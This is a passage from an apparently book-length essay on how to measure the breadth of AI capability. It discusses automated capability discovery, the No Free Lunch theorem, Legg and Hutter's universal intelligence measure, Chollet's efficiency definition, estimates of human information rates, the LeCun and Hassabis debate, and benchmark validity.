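A model can cover every outcome without following instructions. Two image generators reached every level of colour saturation, but the correlation between the level requested and the level produced was below 0.1. As with the program that picks tokens at random, the user has almost no control over which result appears.

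### Using models to list abilities

In the methods above, researchers choose the websites or the property to measure. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) gives most of the choice to a language model. This model, called the scientist, proposes a type of task and writes a program to set and mark examples. It then compares the proposal with the most similar earlier ones and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The model under test, called the subject, attempts each remaining task several times. The system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

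With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 proposals produced 1,330 new tasks. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues in one task but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row in another. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of a sample of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic marking, although it was slightly too generous and less reliable on the hardest tasks.

The 1,330 figure is a number of tasks, including ones that GPT-4o failed, so it isn't a number of abilities. It also depends on when the researchers stopped. About 20% of proposals still counted as new at the end, so another 5,000 proposals would have added about 1,000 tasks if that rate had continued. A clustering program sorted the tasks into 25 groups by the similarity of their descriptions, but a different setting for the minimum group size could give a different number of groups.

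Lu and colleagues report that repeated runs gave similar collections of tasks. That makes the result more reliable for GPT-4o, but a different scientist might find different tasks interesting. Lu and colleagues also gave the 1,330 tasks to a weaker model, Llama3-8B. The two models' success rates can be compared, but GPT-4o had adjusted the tasks' difficulty to its own performance and may never have proposed a task that only Llama could do.

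Later work shows that the count depends on the proposer. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) had one model ask questions about photographs to find the weaknesses of another. They then listed the skills needed to answer the questions, grouped similar skills and dropped any group with 20 or fewer questions. The questions covered 109 skills before the questioner was fine-tuned on existing collections of difficult questions and only 99 afterwards, even though the same model under test then got more of the valid questions wrong (37% versus 32%). Asking more questions could also raise the number of skills, because more groups would have over 20 questions.

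A fixed list makes the count easier to compare. *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. GPT-4o explored the game and described what it had done, and the agents learned from these descriptions and the recorded moves. GPT-4o also watched the agents play and explored again to find skills they lacked. Many tasks proposed in advance turn out to be impossible, and exploring first avoids this problem.

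Yang and colleagues tested the agents on 22 tasks that the game's designers had already defined, and counted a skill as learned if the agent succeeded in at least five of ten attempts. Qwen2.5-7B went from 9 skills to 15, the same number as GPT-4o without training, and Llama3.1-8B went from 7 to 14. When GPT-4o proposed tasks before exploring, the two models reached only 10 and 11.

These counts share a scale, but they can't exceed 22, and they leave out anything an agent learned that wasn't on the list. They are also imprecise, because an agent whose true success rate is 40% would pass a ten-attempt test about 37% of the time.

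## Can capability be averaged over every possible task?

A score on Crafter's 22 tasks depends on which tasks its designers chose. One way to avoid choosing is to include every possible task and weight them all equally. But David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that, for search problems, every search method then gets the same average score, so the score can't be used to compare them. Computer scientists call this result the No Free Lunch theorem.

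A small example shows why. Three boxes stand in a row, and each either contains a coin (1) or is empty (0), so there are 8 possible arrangements. A searcher opens the boxes one at a time, without repeats. Ann always goes from left to right. Ben starts in the middle, then opens the left box next if he found a coin and the right box if he didn't.

| Boxes (left, middle, right) | What Ann finds, in order | What Ben finds, in order |
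|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |

The last two columns contain the same eight sequences in a different order. Any score that depends only on what the searcher finds therefore has the same average for Ann and Ben. For example, both find a coin within two boxes in 6 of the 8 arrangements.

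This holds for every possible rule. If we know a searcher's rule, we can work out the arrangement from the sequence. The first result shows what was in the first box, the rule then determines which box came next, and so on. Two different arrangements therefore never give the same sequence. Since there are eight arrangements and eight possible sequences, each sequence appears exactly once. The same argument works for any finite number of boxes and any finite number of possible contents for each box. It also covers searchers who choose boxes at random, because that is equivalent to picking a fixed rule at random.

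One searcher can still do better than another on some arrangements. Suppose Carla opens the left box and then the right one. In the four arrangements where the left and middle boxes match, she finds a coin within two boxes three times, and Ann only twice. In the other four, Ann succeeds every time and Carla three times, so each succeeds in six of the eight. Cullen Schaffer had earlier proved a similar law for programs that learn to classify examples.

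If every possible arrangement of coins gets equal weight, opening some boxes doesn't help predict what is in the others. Whatever the opened boxes contain, exactly half of the arrangements that are still possible have a coin in any given unopened box. Real tasks usually have patterns that a system can learn, so a useful measure of breadth has to give some tasks more weight than others.

### Weighting tasks by simplicity

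The best-known proposal gives more weight to simpler tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which combines capability and generality. They turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

Here π is the agent's policy. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. Because it determines the rewards, an environment includes a goal as well as a setting. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

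K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A trillion coin flips almost always have high complexity because no program much shorter than the sequence can reproduce them. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so we have to fix a language in advance. Legg and Hutter call this language the reference machine. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)).

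They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and it gives 58 for the fifth. So 58 is consistent with the series, but it would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

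Occam's razor can fail in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying yes wins the note until the thirteenth round, when he shoots anyone who says yes. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. A good test should therefore reward sensible choices on average over many environments.

### A version with three environments

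Suppose there are only three environments. The first rewards the agent for pressing the same button every time, the second rewards it for alternating between two buttons, and the third is chess. Let their complexities be 2, 3 and 8 bits (real ones would be much higher), so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/256. The table shows each agent's expected reward in each environment, using invented numbers.

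| Agent | Same button | Alternating | Chess | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Plays only chess | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.004 |
| Learns which button pays best | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.288 |
| Also remembers its last action | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.338 |

The three agents that aren't chess programs rank in the same order that Legg and Hutter derive for similar agents. Legg and Hutter also expect a very low score for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, because it could only play chess. In our example, playing chess perfectly adds only 0.004 to an agent's score, out of a maximum of 0.379.

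The weights reflect how complex an environment is, not how difficult it is. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment whose behaviour is hard to predict, but which gives the highest reward whatever the agent does, so every agent succeeds in it.

Critics have used the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that no measure of universal intelligence is possible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes all environments have equal weight, while their measure weights them unequally. There are also infinitely many computable environments, so giving each the same positive weight would make the total infinite.

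The weights create a different problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 determine nearly the whole score. Some concentration is unavoidable, because if infinitely many weights add up to a finite total, a finite number of tasks must account for almost all of it, but these need not be the tasks people care about.

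*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. The number series example shows that people who write intelligence tests favour simple answers, but not that the tasks a system will face are mostly simple.

### Changing the reference machine

Now suppose we choose a programming language with chess built in. Chess might then have a complexity of 1 bit, while the two button games have 4 and 5. The weights become 1/2 for chess and 1/16 and 1/32 for the button games. The chess program, which previously came last, now scores 0.50, and every other agent scores below 0.09.

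Changing the language can change complexities only by a limited number of bits, because a translator of fixed length lets programs written in one language run in another. This makes Kolmogorov complexity fairly stable for very long strings. But in the formula, each bit of difference changes a weight by a factor of two, so a 100-bit translator can change it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly the choice of machine can distort scores. Hutter also helped create the measure. He and Leike describe an environment in which the agent's first action earns it a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever. They then choose a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and divides the rest among all environments as before. The machine satisfies the definition because every environment still has some weight. An agent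 that makes the right first choice scores above 0.999, and one that makes the wrong choice scores below 0.001, whatever else either can do.

We can do this to any agent whose first action we know, by deciding which choice is bad. Leike and Hutter apply it to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward under the original weights. AIXI has the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but on another machine it can score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1.

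The weights given to environments can also rank almost any agent near the top. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of environments as long as the agent does exactly what the policy would do. After the first deviation, the environment gives no more reward. If this environment has enough weight, no agent can do much better than copy the policy, so the policy itself gets almost the highest possible score.

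Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require that short programs translate between a new machine and a standard machine, but we would still have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other, and found that the procedure never settles on an answer. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, also concludes that the measure is biased unless we restrict which machines are allowed.

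These results prove that someone could rig the score, but not how much it would vary between ordinary programming languages. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, argue that very powerful agents would do well on any machine if they could practise on samples from it before the test. Legg and Veness expect the choice of machine to matter for weaker agents, but not enough to make a test useless.

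### Tests that approximate the formula

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every environment, so nobody can compute the exact score. Legg and Hutter accept this because they distinguish a definition from a test. They use randomness as an analogy. If we defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passes them all. They think it is better to have a strict definition and keep improving the tests.

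Legg and Veness estimated the score without calculating any complexities. They generate random programs one symbol at a time and use each program as an environment. A program with one more bit is half as likely to appear, so the sampling itself applies the weights. The agent's score is its average reward over the sample. A randomly chosen bit at the start of each program determines whether the rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

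They wrote the environments in BF, a language with only eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces random values. They limited each program to 1,000 steps per turn and discarded any that exceeded the limit, because some programs never finish. They tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs.

After 100,000 turns in each environment, the agents finished in the order that Legg and Veness expected. The random agent came last. An agent that only tracked the average reward for each action did better, followed by three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how good each action is in each situation. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, did best. With fewer turns, MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned more slowly, while the others kept their order. So which agent was the most general depended on how long the agents had to learn.

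The ranking changed little when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the positions of the observation and the reward. But they tried only versions of the same machine. The agents were also small learning programs whose ranking the researchers could guess in advance. It is less clear what we should conclude from a surprising result.

In a related test, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used small environments with three, six or nine states, and people did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect this is because the environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. They may be right, but accepting their explanation means judging the test by whether its environments resemble the tasks we think matter.

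The C-test, developed by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, uses letter series instead of environments. Its measure of complexity counts running time as well as program length, which makes the measure computable. The series "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between two simpler series. Legg and Hutter say people's results on the test were reasonable, but they object that it never requires the test-taker to explore or act. The test also takes a lot of computation to construct. To find the complexity of one 15-symbol program, a computer had to run more than 2 trillion others.

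### Skill per unit of knowledge and experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone, however many tasks are tested. Developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or giving it unlimited training data, so a high score may reflect only what they supplied.

Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a strong human player must have learned, and a person who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its developers may have worked out for themselves how it should play. According to Chollet, no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

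He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a stated scope of tasks. In simplified form, the score for one task is

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience),

and we average this over the tasks in the scope. Prior knowledge is what the system has before it starts to learn, and experience is what it gets from practice. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a new card game, and the game is equally difficult for both. Each begins with 100 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 100 units of experience and the other needs 9,900. The first scores 50 times as high, because we divide by 200 in one case and 10,000 in the other.

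Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already seen. It depends on how much a full solution needs beyond the shortest program that solves the practice examples. Suppose a system practises sums such as 23 + 34, in which no column adds up to more than 9. The shortest program that gets them right might add each column separately. That program also solves 41 + 52, so this sum has no generalisation difficulty. The program fails on 27 + 35, which requires carrying a digit.

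Without this factor, a system could get a high score by learning trivial variations of what it already knew. But the factor brings back the problem of choosing a reference machine. On a machine with ordinary addition built in, the shortest program for the practice sums is already a full solution, so 27 + 35 would have no generalisation difficulty either.

It is also hard to calculate. In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) say that Chollet's framework gives no usable number for generalisation difficulty, and they propose a way to measure it. In their method, a system turns an English description of a task, such as finding and playing a video, into a diagram of connected steps. The task's difficulty is how much the correct diagram differs from the most similar ones in the training data. This is easy to compute, but the result depends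 on which steps the diagram language provides. Adding a single step for "find and play a video" makes that task look much simpler.

Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet about whether the definition of intelligence should include efficiency. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we wouldn't consider it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They would also accept as intelligent a system that uses a gigantic table of stored answers, provided it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Chollet would count the table's size against it. The two sides disagree less about learning from experience, because Legg and Hutter's formula also gives higher scores to agents that start collecting rewards sooner.

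Chollet measures how efficiently a system can gain new capabilities, which is different from what it can already do. A safety tester who wants to know whether a model can write a computer virus doesn't need to know how much training data it took. Efficiency matters when the tester wants to predict how the model will cope with a task that nobody has prepared it for. Chollet says that performance on a task is the right measure when that task is all we want the system to do. His benchmark, ARC, consists of unfamiliar puzzles that rely on a stated list of prior knowledge, chosen to be close to what people are born with.

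### Counting again

Two other proposals use counts of the kind Ashby introduced. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) scores a system by taking the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce and dividing by the length of its description in bits. A logic gate with two possible outputs and a four-bit description scores log₂ 2 / 4 = 0.25. A table of 1,024 stored answers of 10 bits each scores log₂ 1,024 / 10,240, or about 0.001.

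By this measure, the logic gate scores higher than a human brain, which Choi estimates would take about 10¹⁴ bits to describe. Choi therefore cares less about the score itself than about how it changes as the domain grows. A multiplication program can handle longer and longer numbers without getting longer itself, so its score rises without limit. A table has to grow with the number of answers, and its score falls towards zero. This separates a general method from memorised answers. However, a program that only repeats what the user types also has a fixed length and an unlimited number of outputs. To explain why multiplication is more impressive, we have to say which domain matters.

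Michael Timothy Bennett starts from the same problem as Occam's razor, which is how to choose between explanations that fit the evidence. In a 2023 paper, he proposes choosing the "weakest" one, meaning the one that leaves the most possibilities open, instead of the shortest. Suppose a system has seen that 1 goes with 2 and that 2 goes with 4. A rule that lists only these two pairs allows two possibilities, while the rule "double the number", applied to the numbers from 1 to 10, allows ten. Bennett would prefer the doubling rule, regardless of its length.

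A rule's weakness is a count of what it permits, and like other counts it depends on how we describe the possibilities. The rule "1 goes with 2, 2 goes with 4, and any other number can go with anything" permits far more than ten pairs but gives no information about what 3 goes with. It is a candidate only if the system's vocabulary can express it.

### Where the choice of tasks goes

Carla and Ann count as equally good at finding coins unless we know that neighbouring boxes tend to match. Each of these definitions needs information of this kind. Legg and Hutter put it in the weights and the reference machine, Chollet in the scope and the account of prior knowledge, Choi in the domain, and Bennett in the vocabulary.

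Legg and Veness acknowledge that the choice of reference machine affects how much weight each task gets. A machine similar to Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would give more weight to tasks with list-like structure, and one similar to Prolog, a language for logic, would favour tasks with logical rules. A very simple machine would favour small abstract puzzles like those in some IQ tests. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex machine should resemble the real world, so that each task's weight matches how likely a system is to face it. Researchers could partly check such weights by recording which tasks come up, but the result would depend on whose tasks they recorded, as with the goals in POWER.

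## How general are people by these counts?

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people choose what to do at only about 10 bits a second. They reviewed nearly a century of measurements, from laboratory experiments to video game tournaments.

Their main example is a typist copying a handwritten manuscript. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or 10 keystrokes a second if a word has five characters. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each keystroke would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits. But English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. In an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Meister expressed this rate another way, saying that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

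The count grows quickly with time. A minute of typing carries 600 bits, which corresponds to 2⁶⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, distinguishable sequences.

This figure is for ordinary English, so it is closer to effective empowerment than to capacity. Zheng and Meister point out that typists slow down sharply when they type random characters. But a typist who still typed three random letters a second would produce 14 bits a second, more than with English.

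Other activities give broadly similar rates:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

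A pack of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so each order carries about 226 bits of information. A record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 226 / 12.74 = 17.7 bits a second.

The highest rates in the table are about ten times the lowest, and part of the difference may come from how they were calculated. Zheng and Meister give 39 bits a second for speech but only 13 for listening to an English talk, assuming 160 words a minute and 1 bit per character. The same words carry the same information whether spoken or heard, so the two figures probably treat the predictability of language differently. "Tens of bits a second" is therefore a safer summary than "10 bits a second".

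Each of these rates measures how quickly a person chooses among the alternatives in one task, but not how many kinds of task she can do, so none of them measures generality. Someone who can only type may have the same rate at the keyboard as someone who can also cook, drive and repair a roof.

### What the figure leaves out

Zheng and Meister compare this output with what the senses take in. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and divide it by the output of 10 bits a second, which gives a ratio of 100 million to one.

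The ratio depends on where we measure. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits a second or less, which makes the ratio at least ten times smaller. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an older estimate of 10 million bits a second for vision and about 40 for conscious processing, a ratio of about 250,000.

The two sides of the ratio also use different standards. The figure for the eye includes every difference in light that a cone can signal, while the figure for typing includes only differences that affect the text. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the behavioural rate assumes a task and a set of possible actions. Pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder or blinking does not. As with Ashby's semaphore, an observer who recorded more detail would find more information in the same behaviour.

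Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He said that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but accepted the low figure for conscious tasks. The following year, he and J. A. Pruszynski published a critique in *Nature Neuroscience* titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

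Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the subject, roughly estimates how much higher the rate could be. It divides the body into 14 groups of joints, allows each group 10 positions and records them 10 times a second. This gives 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits a second.

But this calculation treats every combination of positions as equally likely. A knee that was bent a tenth of a second ago is probably still bent, and its position is related to those of the hip and ankle. *Counts of mechanical, external configurations compared to computational, internal configurations*, which proposes a similar count for bodies and machines, lists such correlations among its limitations. It also notes that some movements are too small or too fast for a person to see.

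Zheng and Meister answered several objections in their original paper. One concerns an artist who paints whole cityscapes from memory after a helicopter flight. Suppose he correctly remembers 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles. He would have taken in about 10,000 bits during the 45-minute flight, or only about 4 bits a second.

They also considered unconscious learning. Kittens raised among vertical stripes see edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, and their brains adapt to this. Learning the narrower range takes only log₂ (180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a good reply to the claim that the brain unconsciously stores most of what it sees, but it doesn't address Sauerbrei's point about the continuous control of movement. It is reasonable to treat balance as irrelevant for a typist, but not for a tightrope walker, whose task is to balance.

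### Catalogues of animal behaviour

Biologists count animal behaviour more directly. They watch a species and list its distinct actions in a catalogue called an ethogram, or they record its calls and songs to measure its vocal repertoire. They also count reports of innovations, or new behaviours, such as blue tits opening milk bottles on British doorsteps.

These counts depend on the unit we choose. A bird that sings 10 different notes has a repertoire of 10 if we count notes, but up to 1,000 if we count songs of three notes.

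Behaviour counts also rise with observation time. Suppose a species has 20 common behaviours that each occur about once an hour, and 30 rare ones that each occur about once in 1,000 hours. An observer would expect to see about 23 of the 50 in 100 hours and 46 in 2,000 hours. If two species both had this repertoire, but biologists had watched one for 100 hours and the other for 2,000, the second would appear to have about twice as many behaviours. A fair comparison needs equal observation time or an estimate of the unseen behaviours, such as Chao's. Innovation counts need a similar correction, because people are more likely to notice new behaviour in a garden bird than in one that lives in a remote forest.

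Even a complete catalogue of a species' behaviours may not predict how well the species solves problems. It lists what the animals did where people watched them, and many of the entries may be variations on a courtship display. Counts of innovations are more promising, because each innovation is a new behaviour and some solve a problem. To test whether these counts predict problem solving in general, researchers would have to give many species the same unfamiliar problems.

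### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether people are general at all. LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reported both sides in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

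One of LeCun's arguments is that a visual cortex with a million binary inputs could compute only a tiny share of the possible functions. A function is a rule that gives an output for every possible input. The three boxes that Ann and Ben searched have 8 possible arrangements of coins, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions that answer yes or no to each arrangement. Five boxes have 32 arrangements, which allow 2³², or about 4.3 billion, functions. In general, n binary inputs allow 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions.

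The same holds in a much smaller case. A 7 by 7 grid of black and white squares has 2⁴⁹, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, patterns, so there are 2 to the power 5.6 × 10¹⁴ ways to sort them into two groups. If a brain takes about 10¹⁴ bits to describe, as Choi estimates, there are at most 2 to the power 10¹⁴ different brains. Even if each brain sorted the patterns differently, together they would cover only a vanishingly small share of the ways to sort them.

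Nearly all of these functions have no pattern, so specifying one means listing its answer for every grid. At 10 bits a second, a person would need about 1.8 million years to read the list. This supports LeCun's remark, quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025), that "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine" but can't imagine many others. It also suggests that most of the missing functions matter little, since nobody could say what they were for.

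Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, as the No Free Lunch theorem implies, but his claim is about what a system could learn in principle. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Hassabis argues that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, and so are "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". Every way of sorting the 7 by 7 patterns is computable, because a long enough table can list the answer for each pattern. A person with unlimited time and paper could look up any answer in that table.

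Both claims can be true. LeCun's is about what share of all functions a brain of fixed size can compute, while Hassabis's is about whether a brain with unlimited time and memory could compute every computable function.

Neither question helps much to distinguish people from other systems. The share of functions is close to zero for every finite machine, including the largest computers. At the other extreme, the eight-symbol programming language BF can express any computable function if memory is unlimited, but few people would call it intelligent.

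### One person and many people

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors continued the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They reply that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, their limited memory, time and attention restrict them to a tiny part of the possible problems. The conditional analysis of capability supports this reply, because no one lives long enough to read a table that takes 1.8 million years to read.

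People often confuse two claims about how general human intelligence is. One is that an average educated adult can do many different things, such as plan, move around, recognise objects and think abstractly. The other is that human intelligence can specialise in any given task, whether medicine, plumbing or chess.

Suppose there are 1,000 trades, and a lifetime is long enough to learn three. How general people are then depends on whether we count the trades each person can do (3), the trades each person could have learned with different training (1,000), or the trades a town with enough people can do as a group (1,000).

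Hassabis's best examples mostly describe what people achieve as a group. He finds it amazing that people evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and everything else in modern civilisation, "from science to 747s". But no single person could build a 747. A person making choices at 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day would produce about 10 billion bits in 50 years. Eight billion people would together produce as much in about an eighth of a second, provided they didn't all do the same thing. People can also write down what they learn, so the next generation doesn't have to rediscover it.

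Goldfeder and colleagues think it is wrong to call people general, as in both claims, because the reasoning is circular. It defines generality by what people can do and then uses people as the model of it. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, who is very good compared with other people but much worse than ordinary computers. LeCun said on the podcast that people lack the memory to explore enough possible moves. Some animals also outperform people at tasks such as echolocation (finding their way by the echoes of their own calls).

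These examples show that people do not perform best at everything. They are weaker evidence about the range of things people can do, because a person who plays chess badly can still play it.

### Measuring the speed of learning

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They propose measuring it by how fast the system learns new skills. They say this is closest to Chollet's definition, but they object to his use of the word "general" and of human intelligence as the standard for AI.

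Speed of learning is more informative than LeCun's share of functions or Hassabis's in-principle limit, because researchers can measure it and it differs between systems. But unlike Chollet's score, it isn't adjusted for prior knowledge.

The measure also needs a list of tasks. Suppose one system learns a card game in an hour and a language in a year, while another takes a day for the game and a month for the language. Which one adapts faster depends on how much each task matters. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the list to useful tasks but leave the definition of usefulness to others. The ranking of these two systems depends on that definition, although they say their argument doesn't.

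They expect the best systems to be specialists, because a system with limited resources has fewer for each task as it learns more tasks. One of their examples is AlphaFold, an AI system that made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures by concentrating on that problem. They doubt that a system built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry could match a specialist at either. But they allow an exception for a system that sends each task to the right specialised part. Such a system could be both broad and highly skilled, like a town that has 1,000 trades although each resident knows only three.

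## What does a benchmark score show?

A benchmark fixes in advance which tasks count. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model gets a description and the code from before the fix. The model passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026.

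Strictly, 80.9% means only that a model passed the tests on about four in five of these problems. To conclude anything more useful, we need three inferences:

1. From the items to the task: the model would do about as well on other problems of the same kind.
2. From the task to the ability: it succeeds because it can program, and not for some other reason, such as having seen the answers.
3. From the ability to its use: someone who gives the model programming work will get software that does what they need.

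Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't check a test directly against a trait such as personality because they can't observe the trait itself.

### Can a list of tasks stand for everything?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) made the first full case that no finite set of tasks can represent general ability. Its title comes from a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

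One of their examples is GLUE, a set of English tasks that its creators presented as a test of general language understanding. The creators asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals and kept eight or nine, partly for practical reasons such as licensing. Another example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures whose creators wanted to map the whole world of objects. About 45% of its images came from the United States and about 1% from China.

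A finite sample can be enough, as when pollsters estimate a country's views from 1,000 voters, because they know roughly who the voters are and can draw from them at random. But nobody has a list of all the things that count as understanding language to draw from. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks, as distinct from its score on a fixed set. A random sample of tasks could estimate that average, but someone still has to choose the distribution, just as someone has to choose the distribution of goals in POWER.

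Raji and colleagues don't object to benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. A bank that wants to transcribe its customers' calls can test a system on a random sample of recordings and use the score to estimate how well the system will transcribe the rest.

### How researchers choose what to test

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmarks for language models support the claims made for them. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for relevant keywords, which left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then selected 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

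Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 7.0% of the papers chose their items purely at random from a defined set, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity.

Even the first inference can be weaker when test items are chosen for convenience. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on these problems wouldn't predict how well it does with larger numbers.

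The review's percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference, including some that developers cite when announcing new models.

Research also covers some abilities far more than others. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) divided abilities into 14 areas based on human psychology and used language models to sort 15,934 papers among them. Meaning in language was a main subject in 22.3% of the papers, and reasoning was in 21.3%. Six areas each appeared in fewer than 2%: social reasoning, emotion, theory of mind (working out what others think), creativity, cultural competence and moral reasoning. All 100 papers on moral reasoning dealt with moral judgement, but only 11 dealt with putting it into practice.

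These figures include papers that tried to explain or improve an ability, so they aren't a direct count of tests. But anyone who measures a model's generality by averaging the available benchmarks will probably give most of the weight to language and reasoning.

### Do tests measure what their names suggest?

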